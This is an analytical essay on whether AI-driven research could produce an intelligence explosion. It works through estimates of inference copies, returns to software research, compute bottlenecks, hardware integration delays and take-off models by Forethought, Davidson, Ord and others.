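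At 10 tokens per second each, that would be 2.9 million copies. A larger model would not necessarily mean fewer copies. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and generation takes two, so the chips can generate three tokens in the time they took to train on one, whatever the model's size.

This assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as they are at training, but they usually aren't. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. In training, one reading serves thousands of tokens. In generation, each copy must finish one token before it starts the next, so one reading serves only one token for each copy sharing the chips, and the calculating units are often idle while they receive data from memory. If utilisation fell from 40% in training to 4% in generation, the example would give 290,000 copies.

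Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly estimates that the chips behind a leading model of the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and that the number would be many millions within a few years.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day with all its capacity for running models, four times as many as the chips in the example at full efficiency. The paper counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced about that many in attempts of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. OpenAI's capacity is then equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. By the same method, the chips in the example would do the work of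 about five million researchers at full efficiency, or 500,000 at the lower utilisation.

Such numbers are too high if expert-level work takes much more computation than today's models use. Forethought points out that the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about the number of researchers the leading companies already employ.

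Developers have started to use more of their research chips this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth that large means the share started below 1%, and it may still be small.

### Hardware overhang and the chips already in use

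Sandberg thought a sudden jump was likely if AI came late, when there was a hardware overhang. Critics object that developers close to building such an AI would already be using all the computers they could get.

Recent growth supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continue and training runs don't get longer, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips rises by 20% to 50% a year. The later an AI arrives, the less spare computing power there would be relative to what its developer already has.

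Renting chips could still help, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 did. But a developer that doubled its chips by renting would only double the number of copies of the model it could run, a small gain compared with switching chips from training to running the model. The critics are right that the training chips are already in use, but training is the best use for them only until a model exists that can do research.

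The jump would also be smaller than you would expect from the number of copies, because slightly weaker models would already be doing part of the research. Forethought gives the example of an AI that could make software progress 30 times as fast. If earlier systems had already made it ten times as fast, the new AI would only triple the pace.

A developer can make this switch only once with the same chips. After that, the number of copies grows only if the software becomes more efficient or more chips arrive.

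### The returns to software research

Whether software progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Forethought explains this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The table compares two cases, one where the number of papers needed triples each time and one where it grows by half.

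| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if they triple | Time | Papers needed if they grow by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

When the papers triple, progress slows down, which Forethought calls a fizzle. When they grow by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The doubling times then add up to eight months, so the model gives infinite progress by that point, though real software would reach physical limits first.

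The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the toy model it is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. In general,

time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

so doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below. If the first takes 30 days and *r* is 3, the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. A fizzle can therefore be fast for a while.

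Forethought's simulation study uses 1.2 as its middle estimate of *r* for the time when AI takes over all AI research. The study starts from Epoch AI's comparison of gains in training efficiency with the number of researchers in computer vision, then makes five adjustments.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
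| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after training adds further gains | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | about 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that make new algorithms possible | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find between now and about 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the margin by which the result exceeds 1. For instance, Forethought doubles *r* in the second step after weighing a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments against 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If it had used 1.7 and left the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would be almost exactly 1. Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of its middle estimate, and puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

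If *r* is 1.2, the acceleration would be slight. The simulation also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and for the need to run experiments, which together multiply the exponent in the formula by 0.3. Each doubling then takes 97% as long as the one before. *r* also falls as software approaches its limits, and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to them.

Most of the speed in the middle case comes from the first step, when AI takes over the research. Forethought assumes that 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. That is 900 times as much labour, but Forethought expects software progress to become only eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. If software accounts for half of recent AI progress, an eightfold speedup in software with no new chips would make overall progress four times as fast as it has recently been. Forethought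 therefore puts the chance of at least three years' progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of ten years' progress at about 20%.

Chan and colleagues use higher values of *r*, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which they take from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. This result also depends on λ, which describes how well research can proceed in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.4, so doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems too high, since researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some effort. The tenfold speed-up would take about three years with Forethought's λ of 0.6 and the same *r*.

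All three ranges that Chan and colleagues report for *r* extend above 1, and two also extend well below it. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves this shortage out of its model, but acknowledges that it could hold progress back.

### Why experiments might hold software back

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new training method works, so they have to train models with it, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers have to share them for experiments, and the chips that run the researchers can't also run experiments. As ideas get harder to find, each improvement may also take more experiments than the last.

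How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, like gas and electric heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per worker. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

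A standard formula for the pace of research *Y*, with compute *K* and labour *L* given equal weight, is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *Y* can't rise above (½)^(1/ρ). Forethought uses this formula to calculate the highest possible speed. The table also shows the speed when labour grows 900-fold, as in the simulation, before any loss from duplicated work.

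| σ | ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 30 times | No limit |

Epoch AI used an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the table, that elasticity lets progress become at most about six times as fast, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. With an elasticity of 0.9, the limit on speed is so high that it hardly affects the early stages.

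Estimates of how much AI research depends on compute differ widely. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight in research, which implies that the same cut would slow progress by 78%. Labour then has only a third of the weight, so its returns fall by a factor of three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and progress on fixed hardware would gradually slow down.

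### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each they estimated wages, the number of employees, the price of renting compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then examined how compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute. In their baseline model,

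ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. It came out at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading training runs. The relevant quantity is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a leading run. Better algorithms don't change this ratio, because they make the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

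The two results differ because the price of one operation fell while the price of a leading-size experiment rose. Suppose wages double, the price of compute halves and leading runs become 100 times as large. An operation then costs half as much, but a leading-size experiment costs 50 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the baseline model, they did so because compute became cheaper and could substitute for labor, while in the other model, they did so because experiments became more expensive and they couldn't do without them.

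The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of leading-size experiments constant, but the second model is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

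Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That would be nine times as much for experiments as for training, instead of a third as much. The two estimates may define experiments differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not affect σ. But if the ratio changed over the years, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

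The baseline result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements. Under the formula with equal weights, progress could still become more than 300 times as fast at that value, so the shortage of compute would matter only late in an explosion.

According to Whitfill and Wu, if compute and labour are substitutes, software progress explodes when *r* is above 1, as in Forethought's model. If they are complements, it explodes only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. Under that condition, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

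### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson of Forethought answered the argument from manufacturing a few months earlier, so he does not discuss Whitfill and Wu's data. He thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would probably slow an explosion only after software had improved by several orders of magnitude.

He argues in part that the estimates from manufacturing describe a different situation. They typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AIs doing research would become smarter and faster too. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Bottlenecks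 also appear weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to use whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks.

He also argues that researchers can run more experiments without more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. A critic can reply that only experiments close in size to the leading training runs are informative, and that better efficiency doesn't make more of those possible. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips can support has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

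The historical argument against a strict bottleneck is good, but it doesn't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. The leading training runs grew throughout that decade, and some algorithms work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress made training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some of what researchers count as software progress may therefore have depended on larger machines.

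The number of useful experiments a developer can run on its existing chips depends heavily on how well researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, according to Forethought. If experiments of that size were always good enough, a developer could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full scale. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this factor but treats it as constant. AI researchers could increase it by learning to predict from ever smaller experiments, which would allow more useful experiments on the same chips. But it is easier to predict how well a known design will perform at a larger scale than to find out whether a new design will still work at that scale.

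Davidson also mentions ways to improve AI that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. Any one of these might be enough if it could keep producing improvements for long. But he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware.

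### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. They instead ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to accelerate by itself. On their measure of AI's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, about 60% of the threshold, and they think this figure is rising.

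The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. It also describes AI that does only part of the research, so it is weak evidence of how strong the loop would be after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Work on kernels has a similar limit, since no kernel can exceed the chip's peak speed. AI currently does best at tasks like these, where a program can quickly check the result, so early gains may lead people to overestimate how long software progress can last.

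Companies could settle much of this with information they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When new chips would still set the pace

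The limit from hardware delays applies in full only if software progress stalls without new chips, and there is little evidence that it would stall completely. If the first doubling takes a month, even an *r* of 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, gives an eightfold improvement in the first year. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate comes closest to a stall, since it implies that extra AI researchers would add almost nothing, but it is based on the weakest data.

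The evidence is more evenly balanced on whether software progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that it would, but Ho and Whitfill find that progress is more likely to fizzle than to keep accelerating when they account for compute. If progress did fizzle, an intelligence explosion could still begin with a burst of progress on existing chips, while chips the developer had already ordered continued to arrive. After that, further acceleration would depend on how quickly the developer could obtain more chips and put them to use.

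## What a delay does to estimates of take-off speed

Waiting for new chips slows take-off more when the wait takes up a larger share of each round of improvement, and less when rounds overlap. A few simple models show by how much.

### One round at a time

Suppose each round consists of 12 months of research followed by six months of integration, and the next round can't start until the new chips work. A round then takes 18 months. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a round takes

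12 / 10 + 6 = 7.2 months

which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even if the research took no time at all, the round would last six months, so progress could never be more than three times as fast as before. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. With *R* months of research, *W* months of waiting and research *n* times as fast,

speed-up = (*R* + *W*) / (*R*/*n* + *W*)

The table shows how much faster a round becomes, compared with the original 18 months, if a developer also shortens the integration. In the middle row, half of the integration is software work, which AI speeds up as much as it speeds up research.

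| Integration at the start | Research 10 times as fast | Research takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, none of which AI can shorten | 7.2 months, 2.5 times as fast | 6 months, 3 times as fast |
| 6 months, half of it software work | 4.5 months, 4 times as fast | 3 months, 6 times as fast |
| 2 months, none of which AI can shorten | 3.2 months, 5.6 times as fast | 2 months, 9 times as fast |

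Shortening the time needed to integrate new hardware helps little while research is slow. If research takes a year, cutting integration from six months to two makes a round of research and integration 1.3 times as fast. If research takes 1.2 months, the same cut makes it 2.25 times as fast. A developer therefore gains more from shortening integration as better AI speeds up its research, which supports Forethought's argument that today's delays would not stay fixed during an intelligence explosion.

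The length of a take-off also depends on the number of rounds. A take-off of five rounds lasts seven and a half years at the original speed of research, three years if research is ten times as fast, and at least two and a half years however fast research becomes. If each round brings a larger improvement and two are enough, the minimum falls to one year. Someone who argues that a six-month lag rules out a fast take-off is therefore also assuming that many rounds need new hardware.

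### When rounds overlap

Developers order new chips before the last ones are working, so the rounds don't have to wait for each other. Suppose a company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI chips, and each chip takes six months to put to use. The chips at work today are those that had arrived six months ago, and

1 / √3.3 ≈ 55%

of the current stock. The lag keeps almost half of the chips idle at any moment, but the number at work still grows 3.3-fold a year.

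This changes if the growth comes from the AI itself, because the AI that designed today's new chips is an old one. A simple equation for this is

*A*′(*t*) = *kA*(*t* − *L*)

where *A* is the AI's ability, *A*′ is the speed at which it improves, *k* is the strength of the feedback and *L* is the lag. The present speed of improvement depends on how able the AI was *L* years ago. To find the growth rate *g*, assume that *A* grows as exp(*gt*). Then

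*g* × exp(*gt*) = *k* × exp(*g*(*t* − *L*)), so *g* = *k* × exp(−*gL*)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation. Faster improvement widens the gap between the current AI and the earlier AI that designed today's chips, and this holds growth back.

With a lag of half a year, the growth rate *g* is about 1.13 per year when *k* = 2 per year and about 3.49 when *k* = 20, so feedback ten times as strong makes growth only about three times as fast. The table shows how long the AI's ability takes to double.

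| Lag | Doubling time with *k* = 2 | Doubling time with *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 months | 0.4 months |
| 2 months | 5.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 7.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 9.8 months | 3.8 months |

A six-month lag slows the weak loop by a factor of 1.8 and the strong one by a factor of almost six. As in the first model, the lag slows a loop more when everything else is fast.

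Unlike the first model, this one has no maximum speed. With *k* = 200, the doubling time would fall to 1.2 months despite the six-month lag, because each generation of chips would bring a larger improvement than the last. Even with *k* = 20, ability grows 5.7-fold while one batch of chips is waiting to be used.

The equation is only an illustration, because the values of *k* don't come from data and the model assumes that all improvement requires new hardware and that ideas never get harder to find. It does show that an AI can double its ability several times during one integration lag if designs and deliveries overlap and each brings a large enough gain.

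### Generation time and growth without limit

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the most general treatment of delay. Many earlier models link the speed of progress directly to the AI's current ability. If each doubling of ability multiplies the speed by a fixed factor greater than two, these models predict infinite ability by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Researchers who use such models think the models fit only until physical limits start to matter.

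Ord points out that a real feedback loop works in steps, and he calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. For example, when a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short for most listeners to notice, but one turn of an AI's feedback loop may take months or years.

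Steps change the result a great deal. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1, a turn takes six months, and each turn adds the square of the AI's ability at the start of the turn. A continuous version of this rule,

*A*′ = *A*², with time in units of six months,

reaches infinity after six months. With steps, the AI gets to 2 in that time. Then it continues:

| Time | Ability |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 |
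| 1 year | 6 |
| 1½ years | 42 |
| 2 years | 1,806 |
| 2½ years | 3,263,442 |

The AI never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of turns fit into any period and each turn adds a finite amount. But its growth is already fast by the fifth turn.

For growth without limit in finite time, Ord shows that a loop has to meet two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
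2. The gains from all the turns together have no upper bound.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The second condition is easier to meet, since even a constant gain per turn is enough. Both conditions must hold, so if generation times shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, no gain per turn is large enough to produce a singularity.

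An example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If putting the new machines to use adds a fixed six months to each doubling, ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times, take nine years instead of just under four, and the pace then settles at one doubling every six months.

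So a minimum generation time rules out a singularity, no matter how much each generation adds. Growth is linear if each generation adds a constant amount and exponential if it adds a constant percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, as in the table.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Of the loops he lists, developing a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips takes decades, improving pre-training takes months, and improving scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, takes seconds. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research. An AI that keeps rewriting its scaffolding without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements.

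He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. AI then shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as the AI approaches a limit on its ability.

I think the list of loops is more useful for forecasting than the proof that infinity is out of reach, since few people expected AI to reach it. A minimum generation time slows an explosion only if the AI reaches that minimum before it reaches the limits of its ability. The relevant minimum is that of the shortest loop that can keep producing gains. If software alone can keep producing them, that loop doesn't include the months needed to install a cluster.

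Ord also warns against using the doubling time as a substitute for the generation time. In the table, ability doubles almost 11 times in the fifth turn, or about once every 17 days, yet the turn still takes six months. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would not show that a singularity was coming, because the growth rate can rise steadily forever without one. He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and later reinforcement learning.

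A delay in using new hardware does not make an intelligence explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and left the shape of the curve of progress over time unchanged, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Models that forecast take-off differ in whether they include a delay before new hardware is put to use. Open Philanthropy published one of these models, now partly of historical interest, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). In this model, take-off begins when AI could "readily" automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate the rest.

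Davidson guesses that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from ten times to 100 million times being plausible. He then simulates how quickly the largest training run would grow, as

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

AI that automates part of the research speeds up the first two factors, and the economic growth it brings raises the third. With his best guess for every input, take-off lasts about five years, compared with 12 if AI does none of the work. In 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

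The model includes a delay between the design of a chip and its commercial release, with a best guess of one year and a range from zero to 2.5 years. The upper end allows time to build a new factory. One year is close to the 12 to 14 months that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip needed from tape-out to its first limited use. After the release, the simulated industry still needs time to make enough chips to have a significant effect, but the model has no separate delay for assembling them into a cluster or porting software.

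Davidson varied each input from its slow setting to its fast one while holding the rest fixed. The hardware delay was not among the seven inputs he found most important. The amount of compute needed for the final AI mattered most, followed by the gap between the two levels of AI.

His figures allow a rough estimate of how much a hardware delay would slow take-off. One year before full automation, the median doubling time is 0.3 years for operations per dollar and 0.2 years for software. If those rates held for a year, hardware would improve tenfold and software 32-fold, or about 320-fold together. A one-year delay would leave the chips on sale a factor of ten behind the newest designs, which combined progress at that rate would make up in about five months. A five-month delay is modest in a three-year take-off but serious in a ten-month one. The true delay is probably longer, because the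 estimate ignores the research that better chips would have sped up in the meantime.

The delay also matters little because the fastest simulated take-offs depend mainly on existing chips. Developers use a growing share of the world's chips for a single training run, and Davidson assumes that this share can triple each year until it reaches a cap. Developers still have to gather those chips, connect them and get them to work on one job. The assumed growth rate already allows some time for this, so setting the delay to zero would not remove all the waiting from the model.

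The simulations also leave out the time needed to deploy AI. Davidson corrects for this by judgement. He expects take-off to last about 30% longer because of delays in using AI for research, moving staff to new work and gathering data. He also raises the chance of a take-off shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, since progress might come in a sudden jump. His final median is three years, almost the same as the simulated one, but his 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20. The 30% is a guess not based on records of real hardware.

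The definition of take-off also leaves out the time companies take to adopt AI. It counts a task as one AI can "readily" automate if companies could profitably adapt within a year, whether or not they do so. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, gives a guess of about three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, and about ten years for actual use to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. It gives a 25% chance that the take-off in ability happens within one year and a 40% chance that it takes more than five, partly because chip production is hard to expand quickly.

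Davidson also expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. If the hardware delay is one year, chips designed by the first AIs to match professionals would arrive too late to help. The computing power would have to come from chips that people and weaker AIs had already designed, and most of the further progress would have to come from software.

Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years before AI helped with the research, which now looks too slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles in less than eight months. If that rate also applies to the most capable AI, software contributes more to a take-off than Davidson assumed, and a delay in hardware slows the take-off less.

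### Later models

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, is an economic model of AI automation. Greenblatt reviewed it and found it reasonably comprehensible, but was unsure how it handles some of the most important questions about take-off, including whether AI could substantially change how fast companies build chip factories. If AI could speed up construction, the wait for hardware would shrink as AI improves instead of staying fixed. In the first model above, this would raise the maximum speed-up from three to nine or more.

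In their September 2026 model, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to judge whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises by 1%

The product has to exceed 1 and is now about 0.6, so the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", according to the paper.

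This condition doesn't include a delay. A fixed delay wouldn't change which side of the threshold a loop is on, because a loop in which each gain leads to a larger one still speeds up when every turn takes longer. The delay would change how quickly the acceleration shows. The result of 0.6 is therefore equally valid with a delay of one month or one year, but it can't be used to estimate how long a take-off would last.

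The delay does matter for the paper's definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires AI capabilities to reach infinity in finite time. Ord argues that no loop with a fixed delay can do that, however far above 1 the product rises. Self-sustaining acceleration is still possible. Ord's work also gives reason to treat a product above 1 today as only limited evidence of a coming explosion, because the returns may change as the AI improves.

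Cunningham and colleagues also describe loops that pass through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, the developer spends the money on chips, and the chips produce more capable AI. These loops can start an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to, and they are already running at the level of a single company. The paper leaves them out of its calculation, partly because they are slower. Their slowness doesn't justify leaving them out of a forecast of how long take-off lasts, because the slowest loop that progress depends on may determine the pace.

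### Hardware and software loops together

A developer would run a quick software loop and a slow hardware loop at the same time, and the result resembles the Chicago reactor, in which a few late neutrons controlled the speed of the whole reaction. Suppose each improvement raises effective compute by some small percentage. Through software, it leads on average to *s* further improvements of the same size one month later. Through hardware, it leads to *h* more after *L* months. If the number of improvements per month grows at a steady rate *g*, then

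1 = *s* × exp(−*g*) + *h* × exp(−*gL*)

The first term is the share of this month's improvements that comes from last month's software, and the second is the share that comes from chips whose design began *L* months ago.

The table uses two values of *s* from the literature. The first, 0.6, follows from Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for AI since coding agents appeared. The second, 1.2, is Forethought's middle estimate of the returns to software research once AI does all of it. The value of 0.6 for *h* is a guess, because Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the strength of the economic loops to future work.

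| *s* (software) | *h* (hardware) | Hardware wait | Time for the pace of improvement to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | None | Never; the pace falls |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0 | None | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 12 months | 3.1 months |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 6 months | 2.4 months |

If each improvement leads directly to 0.6 further improvements through software alone, it eventually leads to 1.5 in total, and then the chain ends. Adding hardware raises the 0.6 to 1.2, so the pace of improvement accelerates, but it takes 23 months to double. If software alone produced the same 1.2, the pace would double in 3.8 months, about six times as quickly.

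The hardware lag therefore largely determines the doubling time when *s* is below 1 and *s* + *h* is above 1. In that range, cutting the lag from 12 months to six almost halves the doubling time. When *s* is well above 1, the same cut saves less than a month. If *s* + *h* is below 1, neither loop can sustain an acceleration, and progress continues only as fast as people add money, chips and ideas from outside.

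Delays within the software loop also slow take-off. If each software improvement needed a new three-month training run, a loop with *s* = 1.2 would double its pace every 11 months, barely faster than the weaker software loop with hardware that arrives in six months.

These strengths will probably change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute more to research as it becomes more capable, which would raise *s*. But they cite a test by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. If software research in general ran out of easy gains in the same way, *s* could start above 1 and fall below it, and the wait for new hardware would then determine the speed of take-off.

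The wait for new hardware could also get longer if local opposition blocks data centres, because an AI can't use chips that have no building to house them, however good its software is. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*, such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The table also assumes that software improvements work on whatever chips the developer has. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which they don't:

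capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the compute available for training, and min means the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* is 100. Improving the algorithms from 80 to 100 raises capability from 8,000 to 10,000. Improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from them. If a new cluster then doubles *T* to 200, capability jumps to 40,000. Under this rule, even if AI research became thousands of times as fast, progress would still come in jumps, each time a larger cluster started working.

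Real algorithms are less extreme, and the larger efficiency gains at large scale don't prove that the best ideas need large machines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers whose clusters kept growing had little reason to look for ideas that work on small clusters, and couldn't have tested large-scale ideas without large ones. An AI confined to its existing chips would look for methods that suit them, as university laboratories with small budgets already do.
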